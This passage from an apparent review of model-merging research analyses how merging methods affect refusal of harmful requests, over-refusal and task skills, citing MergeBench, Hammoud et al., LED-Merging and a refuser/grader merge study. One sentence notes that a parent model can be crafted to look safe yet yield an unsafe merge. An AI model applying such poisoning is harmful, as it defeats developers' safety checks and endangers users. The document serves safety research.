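The same calculation works for maths by comparing the five-way merge with one that leaves out the maths specialist. Averaged over two tests per domain, the five-way merge recovered 36% of the safety gap and 50% of the maths gap on the larger model, and 8% and 20% on the smaller one. The refusal rates count every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, so they may overstate how often the models declined.

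The maths specialist seems to have caused much of the safety loss on the larger model. The seven merges that combined safety with other specialists but not maths refused 68% to 86% of HarmBench requests, while the eight that included both safety and maths refused 43% to 54%. Dilution can't explain this split, because safety and maths as a pair refused 54.1%, while safety with the three non-maths specialists refused 74.4%, even though the safety update had half as much weight in that merge. The maths update may have been larger, but Wang and colleagues don't report the sizes of the updates. On the smaller model, the refusal rates of the two groups overlap, and even the best pair refused only 62.5%.

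On Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, every merge refused at least 80% of HarmBench requests, with or without the safety specialist. The merge of all five specialists refused 87.2%, and the merge of the four without safety refused 83.4%. The base model had probably already learned to refuse, and no merge removed much of that behaviour. This also helps explain the high safety percentages on the instruction-tuned models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

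On pretrained models, the choice of method can matter more for safety than for other skills. *RegMean++* (2025) reports scores for merges of MergeBench's specialists but not for the specialists themselves, so we can't calculate how much of each specialist's performance the merges kept. On the pretrained Gemma-2-9B, RegMean scored 71.5 on maths and 54.6 on code, higher than averaging, task arithmetic and TIES on both. But it scored 47.5 on safety, while the other three methods scored 62 to 63. On the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 33.6 on safety, against 59.5 for TIES. A developer who chose a method by its maths and code scores would have picked one of the least safe merges.

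### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Three of MergeBench's four safety tests reward only refusals. The fourth, XSTest, rewards both helping with safe requests and refusing unsafe ones. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first three and fail only the safe requests in XSTest, so its average would be above 75%. Because *CoMerge* combines all four tests in its safety scores, a merged model could keep its score by refusing more requests, safe or unsafe. The three refusal-only tests are also static, so they don't measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

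Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the two behaviours separately in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They compared merging specialists with training one model on mixed data as ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, they used preference training on ten datasets in five groups, three for the separate goals and two for combinations of goals. They trained one specialist on each group, then merged the five. For the data mixtures, they trained a single model on all the groups, choosing the data in three ways. The most successful, Hummer, selects data by how much the datasets conflict.

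The table gives results for safety and honesty. Salad-Bench tests how a model responds to harmful requests, OR-Bench tests whether it answers harmless requests that seem harmful, and HaluEval-Wild tests whether it makes up facts. Higher scores are better on all three.

| | Llama: Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | HaluEval-Wild | Mistral: Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
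| Base model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 92.4 | 27.9 | 53.3 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 59.0 |
| Honesty specialist | 92.2 | 22.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 65.2 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Averaging | 91.7 | 41.5 | 57.8 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 91.4 | 28.3 | 57.3 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 61.0 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 54.3 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 58.7 |
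| DARE | 91.9 | 38.8 | 57.0 | 83.8 | 71.0 | 61.1 |
| TSV-Merge | 89.4 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 61.5 |

Yang and colleagues' main result is that their own method, RESM, improved on the base Llama model by an average of 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture. This is the average of the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where the harmlessness score is the mean of Salad-Bench and OR-Bench. RESM's harmlessness score rose by 35%, entirely because the merged model answered far more of the harmless requests. Its Salad-Bench score fell by more than a point, so it was slightly less safe against harmful requests than the base model.

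Nearly all of RESM's lead comes from less over-refusal, which is a real improvement, since the original Llama scored only 27.0 on OR-Bench. If Salad-Bench were the only measure of harmlessness, the average improvement would be 2.9% for RESM, 2.5% for the best data mixture and 3.3% for plain averaging.

Mistral is a better test of whether a merge keeps what a harmlessness specialist learned, because its specialist gained more than seven points on Salad-Bench. By the retention formula, RESM kept 84% of that gain, task arithmetic 79%, TIES 55% and averaging 47%. RESM also reduced over-refusal, so it didn't keep the gain by refusing requests indiscriminately. The merged models' gains didn't come only from the harmlessness specialist, since the honesty specialist also gained almost six points on the same test. The merges kept none of the honesty gain, and every merge of the Mistral specialists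 scored below the base model on HaluEval-Wild, as did all three data mixtures.

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data. But on each model, only 4 of the 13 merging methods beat the best of the three data mixtures on their average measure. Because they tested 13 merging methods and only three mixtures, the best merge had a better chance of coming out ahead by luck. In a study by He and colleagues, joint training generally did better than merging on the trained domains, especially when the tasks didn't conflict and the data were balanced.

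### How RESM reweights the specialists

RESM modifies TSV-Merge, which splits each specialist's update into simple terms and makes the terms of different specialists perpendicular. Yang and colleagues argue that preference data are noisy and that only unusually large changes reliably reflect what the training was meant to teach. For each layer and each specialist $i$, RESM therefore adds up the sizes of the outliers, meaning entries more than three standard deviations above the average size in their row. If $O_i$ is that total, the specialist's weight in the layer is

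$$\alpha_i=\frac{O_i}{\sum_j O_j},\qquad \Delta_{\text{RESM}}=\sum_i U_{\perp}^{(i)}\big(\alpha_i\,\Sigma^{(i)}\big)V_{\perp}^{(i)\top}.$$

Three specialists with outlier totals of 6, 3 and 1 would get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This weighting seems to help large updates dominate, although Yang and colleagues write that it prevents this. A specialist with larger changes already has larger singular values, and now it also gets a larger weight. Because the weights add up to one, the merged update is also smaller than it would be with every specialist at full strength.

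RESM also chooses how many terms to keep in each layer. If the layer has $d$ dimensions and $\Omega$ is the share of entries smaller than 0.1, it keeps

$$k=\lfloor d\,(0.2+0.6\,\Omega)\rfloor$$

terms per specialist. The idea is to keep more terms in layers where most entries barely changed. But 0.1 is a very high cutoff for a fine-tuning update. The updates that DARE could safely thin were usually within 0.002. If preference training also makes changes that small, $\Omega$ is close to 1 everywhere and the rule keeps about 80% of the terms in every layer. Five specialists would then contribute about $4d$ terms, and a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. Their terms would have to overlap, which is what TSV-Merge tries to prevent.

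Both changes helped in Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama. The average improvement was 13.0% for TSV-Merge alone, 13.6% with only the new choice of terms, 13.7% with only the new weights, and 15.0% with both. Most of the advantage over simpler methods therefore came from TSV-Merge. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of a shorter update.

### Command A and the choice of specialists

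Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes a model for business use and credits merging with giving it expert-level performance across different capabilities. He and colleagues cite it as one of the few production models merged from separately trained specialists, much as their own models were. The report's conclusion gives no figures for any loss of safety or other skills from merging.

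A company that trains its own specialists can include one for safety and choose a merge coefficient that preserves safety. He et al. did both, tuning the coefficients on proxy tasks for all five domains. The proxy task for safety, WildJailbreak, was also part of the safety specialist's training data. Zheng et al. mostly reused those settings, so their high safety percentages come from merges in which safety was one of the goals.

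People who combine downloaded models usually choose them for skills other than safety and tune the merge on those skills. Some of the models may have had no safety training, and none of these experiments isolates that case. The nearest comparison is Wang and colleagues' merges of the other four specialists without the safety specialist. On both Llama models, the merged model refused only about a third of HarmBench's harmful requests.

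## Merging in a model without safety training

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli et al., 2024) gave the first prominent evidence of how a parent model with little or no safety training affects a merge. The merged models were less safe than their safest parent, but some came close to it, while others were less safe than even the least safe parent.

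### Safe chat models and unsafe specialists

Hammoud and colleagues merged two safety-trained chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with specialist models that refused far less often. In the main experiment, they paired Mistral with MAmmoTH2, a science and maths model, and Llama with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical one. They gave each model 1,733 harmful requests from the public BeaverTails collection, once each, and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. The safety score is the percentage of answers judged safe, so the attack success rate is 100 minus this score.

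Hammoud and colleagues merged each pair with TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights. They chose the settings either by trying a grid of values and keeping the merge with the best domain accuracy, or by an evolutionary search, in which each new batch of settings is close to the best of the previous batch. A fourth method, LM-Cocktail, takes a weighted average that favors models with a lower loss on sample questions. The last block of the table shows their proposed remedy.

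| | Mistral + MAmmoTH2: safety | Science and maths | Llama + OpenBioLLM: safety | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| **Grid search for accuracy** | | | | |
| TIES | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 53.3 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| **Coefficients from domain data** | | | | |
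| TIES | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 60.6 | 51.7 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
| SLERP | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| LM-Cocktail | 72.5 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 |
| **Coefficients from domain and safety data** | | | | |
| TIES | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| DARE-TIES | 78.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 73.8 |
| SLERP | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |
| LM-Cocktail | 74.4 | 53.2 | 94.1 | 74.0 |

### Why rewarding accuracy does not protect refusal

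TIES and DARE keep or drop parameter changes by size, by sign or at random, and none of these shows whether a change helps the model refuse. Choosing the merge coefficient by accuracy adds no protection, because biology exam questions never require a refusal. When Llama and OpenBioLLM were merged, the SLERP merge from the grid search and the LM-Cocktail merge both scored 74.1 on biology, so a search that measures only accuracy would rank them equally. On safety, the SLERP merge scored 82.3 and the LM-Cocktail merge scored 92.6.

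Such a search can even favour the unsafe parent. The specialists generated both the domain questions and the answers for the evolutionary search, which rewarded merges for assigning those answers a high probability. This pulls the merge towards the specialist, including its tendency to answer harmful requests. In five of the six comparisons, the evolutionary search produced a merge that was both less safe and less accurate than the one from the grid search.

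### Does one bad model spoil the bunch?

The subtitle suggests that an unsafe parent lowers the merged model's safety to its own level. If safety instead followed each parent's share of the weights, an equal mixture would score halfway between the two parents, which is 78 for Mistral and MAmmoTH2 and 73 for Llama and OpenBioLLM. Without safety data, all seven merges of the Mistral pair scored below 78, and two scored below MAmmoTH2 itself. All seven merges of the Llama pair scored above 73.

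Hammoud and colleagues don't report the coefficients they ended up with, so most of these merges can't test whether safety follows the weights. LM-Cocktail allows a rough test because its formula limits the possible shares. If model $t$ has an average loss of $L_t$ on the sample questions, its share is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{e^{-L_t}}{\sum_s e^{-L_s}} .$$

The LM-Cocktail merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM closed 89% of the safety gap between them. Llama is very unlikely to have received 89% of the weight, because its loss would have had to be 2.1 lower than OpenBioLLM's on answers that OpenBioLLM wrote. Llama probably received half the weight or less, but the merged model still kept most of Llama's refusals. The same method closed only 29% of the gap between MAmmoTH2 and Mistral.

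With three parents, the results were worse. Mistral, the maths specialist WizardMath and MAmmoTH2 had safety scores of 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0. The grid-search merges scored 76.5 with TIES and 72.8 with DARE-TIES, but with evolutionary search on domain data the scores fell to 49.1 and 48.3. LM-Cocktail's plain weighted average scored 62.3, also below all three parents. Hammoud and colleagues found that a public DARE merge, which had over 3,000 downloads by June 2024, also scored below all of its parents. It scored 53.0, while its seven parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0, with an average of 77.5.

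The way Hammoud and colleagues defined task vectors may explain some of these low scores. They measured each specialist's changes from the chat model, not from the pretrained model. For a plain sum, this gives

$$\theta_{\text{chat}}+\sum_t\lambda_t(\theta_t-\theta_{\text{chat}})=\Big(1-\sum_t\lambda_t\Big)\theta_{\text{chat}}+\sum_t\lambda_t\theta_t .$$

With two specialists at a coefficient of 0.75 each, the chat model's share is −0.5, so the merge subtracts some of its safety training. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting a safety task vector can turn a safe model back into an unaligned one. TIES averages the changes instead of adding them, which makes this less likely. A negative share can't explain LM-Cocktail's low score, because LM-Cocktail's shares are always positive.

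Another possible reason is that giving a harmful answer requires ability as well as willingness. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) found in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that the pretrained Llama 3 gave safe answers to 71% of BeaverTails requests. The model had no safety training, so many of those answers probably counted as safe only because they were unhelpful. A merge that follows instructions better than its unsafe parents but has lost the chat model's refusals could score lower on safety than any of them.

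Studies that vary the merging proportions don't agree on a rule for how they affect safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed chat models with their own pretrained versions in shares from 10% to 90%. Safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the pretrained share grew, then levelled off near the pretrained model's score. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges only selected layers, found the best balance of safety and maths when the safety-trained model supplied 10% to 40% of those layers' weights. In *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), adding a model with its refusals removed made two safety-trained models steadily less safe as the coefficient rose.

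Merging in an unsafe parent is risky, but the parent's safety score doesn't reliably predict the merged model's. Hammoud and colleagues advise checking every parent before merging. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that someone can make a parent that looks safe on its own but produces an unsafe model when merged, so the merged model also needs testing.

### Choosing coefficients with safety data

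Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat refusal as another skill when choosing the merging coefficients. An uncensored version of Llama 3 writes harmful questions, and every parent model responds to them. Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals, and the procedure keeps one at random for each question, discarding questions that no parent refused. Each specialist then writes and answers questions in its own field. The experiments used 1,000 examples of each kind.

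The evolutionary search looks for the coefficients $\lambda$ (and settings such as how many changes to keep) that minimise

$$L_{\text{safety}}(\lambda)+\alpha\,L_{\text{domain}}(\lambda),$$

where each $L$ is the merged model's average loss on the stored answers. Hammoud and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3. At 1, safety in the merge of Llama and OpenBioLLM fell from 96.0 to 88.9 and accuracy didn't improve. With safety data alone, accuracy stayed competitive, so for this pair there was little conflict between the two goals.

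Adding safety data raised the TIES and DARE-TIES scores by 16 to 18 points for both pairs, compared with the same search on domain data. With three parents, it raised them by 28 and 33 points. These comparisons overstate the benefit of safety data because the search on domain data did so badly. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the specialist's biology questions with real exam questions, the TIES merge rose from 79.8 to 89.7 without safety data, but only from 96.0 to 96.2 with it.

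The gain over the safest merge made without safety data was 3.2 points for Mistral and MAmmoTH2, 3.5 for Llama and OpenBioLLM, and 4.6 for the three parents. Some of that could be noise, since safety varied by 3 points in a test of how many examples the search needs (95.6 with 200, 93.0 with 500 and 96.0 with 1,000). The safest grid-search merge with similar accuracy would also have been a natural baseline, but Hammoud and colleagues report only the most accurate one.

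Each evolutionary search took about 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs, and each new combination of parents needs its own search. This takes little compute compared with safety training, but far more than a plain merge. The method also needs at least one parent that refuses harmful requests, and it doesn't fully restore safety in every combination. The best merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH2 was still 13 points less safe than Mistral. A single coefficient scales everything a specialist learned, so lowering it to restore refusals also removes some of the skill. Hammoud and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and the safety data contain only harmful questions, so the data don't penalise a merge for refusing harmless ones.

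### Adding an alignment task vector

MergeAlign, from Thakkar and colleagues, keeps the chat model's changes at full strength. It uses task arithmetic with a merge coefficient of 1 to combine a domain specialist and a chat model built on the same pretrained model. With a medical specialist built on Llama 3, it raised the share of safe answers on BeaverTails from 67.8% to 99.7%, matching the chat model, while the average medical score hardly changed, from 61.4 to 61.3. Scaling down either task vector gave worse results. The same method made Qwen2.5-Math worse at both maths and safety. Lee and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math's changes are large enough to destroy a merge even at a quarter of their strength, so adding them in full was likely to fail.

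### LED-Merging

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to separate safety from skill at the level of individual weights. They argue that how much a weight changes doesn't reveal whether it matters for refusal, and that safety and task training often change the same important weights. The three steps of their method are location, election and disjoint merging.

Location scores every weight $p$ by how much it affects the model's answers on a sample of data for task $i$:

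$$I^{\,p}=\mathbb E_{x}\left|\theta^{\,p}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta^{\,p}}\right| .$$

The method scores each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. It computes the scores in both the specialist and the base model, then lists the highest-scoring share of weights in each. Safety is one of the tasks, and its specialist is a chat model.

Election keeps only the weights that appear on both lists. Call this set $E_i$. The disjoint step then removes any weight that is also in another task's set, and the merge applies each specialist's changes only to the weights it has left:

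$$D_i=E_i\setminus\bigcup_{j\ne i}E_j,\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\tau_i\odot m_i ,$$

where the mask $m_i$ is 1 for weights in $D_i$ and 0 elsewhere. If election picks weights 1 and 2 for safety and weights 2 and 3 for maths, weight 1 gets the chat model's change, weight 3 gets the maths specialist's, and weight 2 goes back to its base value. TIES would have kept at least one of the two changes to weight 2, provided it survived trimming.

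The table shows merges of a chat model with a maths specialist and, in the two Llama families, a code specialist. The HarmBench columns give attack success rates, so lower is better. Ma and colleagues didn't test DARE.

| | Llama 3 8B: HarmBench | GSM8K | MBPP | Mistral 7B: HarmBench | GSM8K | Llama 2 13B: HarmBench | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.50 | 81.05 | 1.00 | 54.75 | 50.19 | 28.25 | 52.16 | 31.40 |
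| Maths specialist | 42.00 | 79.00 | – | 46.00 | 75.36 | 45.75 | 64.22 | – |
| Code specialist | 61.25 | – | 33.60 | – | – | 15.50 | – | 22.82 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.00 | 13.12 | 21.80 | 55.75 | 60.88 | 35.00 | 61.56 | 25.80 |
| TIES | 41.25 | 53.01 | 50.20 | 62.00 | 59.21 | 38.25 | 62.92 | 31.40 |
| Model Stock | 23.25 | 52.92 | 47.80 | – | 35.41 | – | 25.17 | 6.20 |
| LED-Merging | 20.75 | 52.39 | 44.60 | 16.00 | 50.34 | 4.00 | 46.40 | 23.80 |

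LED-Merging had the lowest attack success rate in all three model families, often by a wide margin. On Llama 3, its rate was about half that of TIES, and its maths score was nearly the same. Model Stock did almost as well on Llama 3 without using any data, but its merges in the other two families were too damaged for a meaningful safety score.

The task results are weaker than Ma and colleagues suggest. They cite a score of 52.39 on GSM8K as an example of preserving 95% of task performance, but this is only 66% of the maths specialist's score. The unmerged Llama 3 chat model solved 81% of the problems. In the Llama 2 family, LED-Merging scored 16.5 points lower than TIES on maths and also scored lower than the chat model.

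Ma and colleagues also removed the disjoint step from the Mistral merge. The step had improved safety but removed most of the skill that the merge was meant to add. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 63%, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 50.34 to 72.93. On GSM8K, the merged model kept 90% of the maths specialist's advantage over the chat model without the step and less than 1% with it. On the harder MATH problems, it kept 76% without the step and 25% with it.

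The Mistral merge's low attack success rate also can't be explained simply by safety inherited from a parent, since both parents complied with about half of the harmful requests. When Ma and colleagues kept only 10% of the chat model's weights in the location step, the rate fell further, to 7.75%, and the merge's GSM8K score fell to 42.38. Keeping less of the chat model should weaken any safety training it passes on, so the merge may have become worse at carrying out all requests, including harmful ones. Ma and colleagues recognise this problem in other methods and leave out safety scores for merges that no longer follow instructions. They didn't measure over-refusal, which would have helped show whether LED-Merging has a milder form of it.

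*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test. Two of the researchers also worked on LED-Merging, so the test isn't fully independent, and the paper promotes a newer method. They merged a safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Before merging, the safety-tuned model complied with 8% of HarmBench requests and the reasoning model with 46%.

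| | HarmBench attack success rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Safe parent | 8% | 69.42 |
| Reasoning parent | 46% | 87.23 |
| Averaging | 31% | 50.42 |
| Task arithmetic | 40% | 62.17 |
| TIES | 2% | 0.83 |
| DARE | 0% | 0.53 |
| LED-Merging | 36% | 72.48 |
| ReasonAny | 8% | 86.28 |

TIES and DARE look safest here only because the merged models' output had collapsed. LED-Merging kept more maths ability than the other established methods, but it closed only about a quarter of the safety gap between the parents, and plain averaging was safer. LED-Merging also did worse than either parent on a second test, which grades how harmful the answers are.

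ReasonAny changes how the merge selects weights for reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that the base model's GSM8K score recovered to 83 when they added the 10% of the reasoning model's changes with the smallest gradients, but collapsed when they added those with the largest. LED-Merging selects weights with large gradients for every task, so it may discard much of what the reasoning model learned. ReasonAny takes the small-gradient weights for reasoning and the large-gradient ones for safety, then drops any overlap. In this merge, it matched the safe parent on HarmBench and came within a point of the reasoning parent on GSM8K, but on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, it scored 33 to the reasoning parent's 60.

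## Merging a model that refuses with one that grades harm

Most of the safety tests so far count refusals, but some safety work needs finer judgement, such as sorting requests by how harmful they are. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged a model trained to refuse attacks with one trained to grade harm. The merged models still refused most attacks but rarely graded harm correctly. They attribute the loss to the refusal model's longer task vector, but part of it may come from how they measured grading.

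### Two safety specialists

Both specialists are fully fine-tuned copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with a billion weights. They were trained with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data.

The grader trained on about 9,000 of the more than 18,000 medical prompts in *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote the prompts at four levels of harm and then disguised many of them, for example as research for a novel. On patient privacy, a level 0 prompt asks how someone's sister can request her own medical records. A level 1 prompt asks what a friend says in therapy, a level 2 prompt asks how to download an ex-spouse's test results, and a level 3 prompt asks how to hack a hospital database.

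The model that refuses was trained on WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 requests with model responses. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the dataset and reports that it includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to discourage over-refusal.

Choudhary and colleagues merged the two specialists at equal weight by averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. In the last two columns of the table, which come from WildJailbreak, a prompt counts as answered unless the model refuses.

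| | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Averaging kept 88% of the refuser's gain and 16% of the grader's, as measured by the retention formula. TIES kept 90% of the refuser's gain and less than 1% of the grader's. SLERP is nearly equivalent to averaging here because the two models' weights are almost parallel.

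These merges are not destructive in the way the Math and Coder merge was. The averaged model refuses 81% of attacks and only 19% of harmless requests, a 62-point gap, the same as the refuser's. None of the merges refused harmless requests noticeably more often than the refuser did, although Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as a collapse into broad refusal.

### How the longer task vector wins

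The two task vectors are almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refuser's is four to five times as long in each layer. Its length ranges from 0.84 to 1.41 across layers, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grader's. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that the difference in length comes from the refuser's much larger dataset, which gave it about 29 times as many updates.

TIES chooses the sign of each weight's change by adding the models' changes together, which favours the longer task vector. Suppose the refuser's task vector raises a weight by 0.0009 and the grader's lowers it by 0.0002. The sum is +0.0007, so TIES chooses the positive sign and discards the grader's change. If the refuser's task vector pointed in the same direction but were a fifth as long, its change would be +0.00018. The sum would then be negative, and TIES would discard the refuser's change instead.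 Across the whole model, TIES chose the refuser's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

That share is lower than the lengths alone would suggest. If the changes in both vectors followed a normal distribution and one vector were $r$ times as long, the longer one would win a share of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r ,$$

which is 86% for a ratio of 4.5. The refuser's extra length probably lies in a minority of large changes. Perpendicular vectors also conflict on only about half of their weights, so before trimming the grader would lose roughly 37% of its changes and keep the rest. Losing votes therefore doesn't obviously explain a fall from 77.0% to 0.6%.

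TIES may also have applied the refuser's winning changes at full strength, while averaging halved them. Arcee AI's mergekit, which Choudhary and colleagues used, applies them at full strength if its normalisation option is on. They don't report that setting or the share of changes that TIES and DARE-TIES kept. TIES as published keeps the same share of both task vectors, although they say that trimming favours the larger update.

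Averaging has no vote, so the explanation from length has to work differently there. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, prove a simple result about the sum of two perpendicular task vectors. If the shorter one has a length of $\delta$ times the longer one's, the cosines between the sum and each vector are

$$\cos(\tau_{\text{sum}},\tau_{\text{long}})=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},\qquad \cos(\tau_{\text{sum}},\tau_{\text{short}})=\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} .$$

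When the refuser's update is 4.5 times as long as the grader's, the merged update has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the refuser's update and 0.22 with the grader's, so it points almost entirely in the refuser's direction. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that such a merge behaves like the model with the longer update and loses the other model's task.

That conclusion needs another step, because the average contains exactly half of the grader's update however long the refuser's is. For small updates, the change in an output $f$ on a given prompt is approximately

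$$\Delta f\approx\tfrac12\,\tau_{\text{grader}}\cdot\nabla f+\tfrac12\,\tau_{\text{refuser}}\cdot\nabla f ,$$

where $\nabla f$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A longer refuser vector leaves the grader's term unchanged. It does damage only if the refuser's term is large on the grader's prompts, which can happen even when the vectors are perpendicular. Here it very likely does happen. Three of the four CARES levels are harmful requests, and the refuser's training taught it to meet such requests with a refusal.

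### Unequal lengths in other merges

Yoshida and colleagues also varied task vector length experimentally by retraining the usual eight CLIP specialists, one at a time, with ten times the learning rate. This made the retrained model's task vector five to seven times as long. With retuned merge coefficients, average accuracy on the smaller CLIP model fell from 70.4 to 63.6 for task arithmetic and from 74.0 to 59.1 for TIES. The larger loss under TIES is consistent with how it elects signs, by total magnitude. But TIES lost less than task arithmetic on four language tasks with Llama 2 7B, falling from 58.3 to 40.6 while task arithmetic fell from 75.9 to 55.3.

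A higher learning rate changes more than a task vector's length, and a further test suggests that these other changes also affect merging. When Yoshida and colleagues shrank the long task vector to the average length of the others, merged accuracy recovered only slightly. They then also trained the shrunken specialist for 500 steps to reproduce its original predictions, using inputs from its task but no correct answers. With this training, merged accuracy recovered almost completely, to 70.0 for task arithmetic and 73.1 for TIES. They advise against stretching the short vectors instead, because tripling a task vector's length made every specialist worse than the base model on its own task.

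Some pairs differ much more in task vector length. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and the supervised task vector was about 30 times as long as the other. TIES and DARE did poorly on this pair. Yuan and colleagues instead kept the largest 30% of each vector's changes, rescaled the vector to its original length, and searched for a separate merge coefficient for each specialist. The merged model matched or beat methods that combine the two kinds of training. The short vector evidently held something useful, which a shared coefficient would have used poorly. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision models, where merging worked best for the tasks with the shortest and most similar task vectors.

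### The rerun with equal amounts of data

To separate length from the amount of data, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refuser on 9,000 WildJailbreak examples and repeated all four merges.

| | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser, 9,000 examples | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Averaging | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
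| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Models merged by averaging, SLERP and TIES again failed to grade harm. The DARE-TIES merge recovered some of this ability, but its refusal and compliance rates are within a point of the base model's, so it lost almost everything the refusal model had learned.

Choudhary and colleagues take the rerun as causal evidence that the length of the refuser's task vector was the immediate cause of the loss, but the results are mixed. The share of the refuser's changes larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, so its task vector must have become shorter, but they don't report the new length or the new share of sign conflicts won. If the vector's length had suppressed grading, shortening it should have helped. Instead, grading under averaging fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. The merge also kept less of the refuser's own gain,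 62% instead of 88%. Length could explain the lower refusal rate, since a shorter vector has less influence on the merge, but it doesn't explain why grading failed to recover.

Dilution could explain why both skills got worse, since half an update may not be enough to make the model answer with a grade. A simple control would be to add half of the grader's task vector, and nothing else, to the base model. If that model also graded about 12% of prompts correctly, the refuser would not be responsible for the loss under averaging. Choudhary and colleagues don't include this control.

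Choudhary and colleagues' best evidence that length matters is the reversal under DARE-TIES, but it comes from a single merge, and the method drops changes at random. After heavy dropping, DARE-TIES should behave much like a noisy sum of the task vectors, yet the averaged model kept a refusal rate twice as high. Repeating the merge with several random draws would show whether the reversal is reliable. The smaller dataset also made the refuser weaker even before merging, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, so its strength and length changed together.

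### What the grading score measures

A model that picked one of the four levels at random would be right 25% of the time. The base model scored 0.3% and the refuser 0.8%, so they were almost certainly giving some other kind of reply, such as an answer or a refusal. The grader refused only 0.8% of attacks on WildJailbreak, probably because it replied with harm levels, which aren't refusals but don't help an attacker either.

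The grading score is therefore the product of two numbers:

$$\text{score}=f\cdot a ,$$

where $f$ is the share of replies that name a level and $a$ is the accuracy of those replies. The best merge in the main experiment scored 12.9%. If it was as accurate as the grader whenever it named a level, it did so for 17% of the prompts. If it was only guessing, it named one for 52%. In the first case the merge has kept the grader's judgement and seldom uses it, while in the second the judgement is gone. Choudhary and colleagues report only the product. The same ambiguity applies to the 20.0% for DARE-TIES, which is also below chance.

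Research on forgetting gives reason to take the difference seriously. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that when a model seems to forget an old task during new training, it has often kept the knowledge but stopped applying it to that task. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Its recall of some old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although it never saw those facts again. In a two-layer model of the same process, the new training shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in one direction, towards the new answers. When recall was lowest, the model still ranked the correct answer first for most of the old facts when limited to the old kind of answer.

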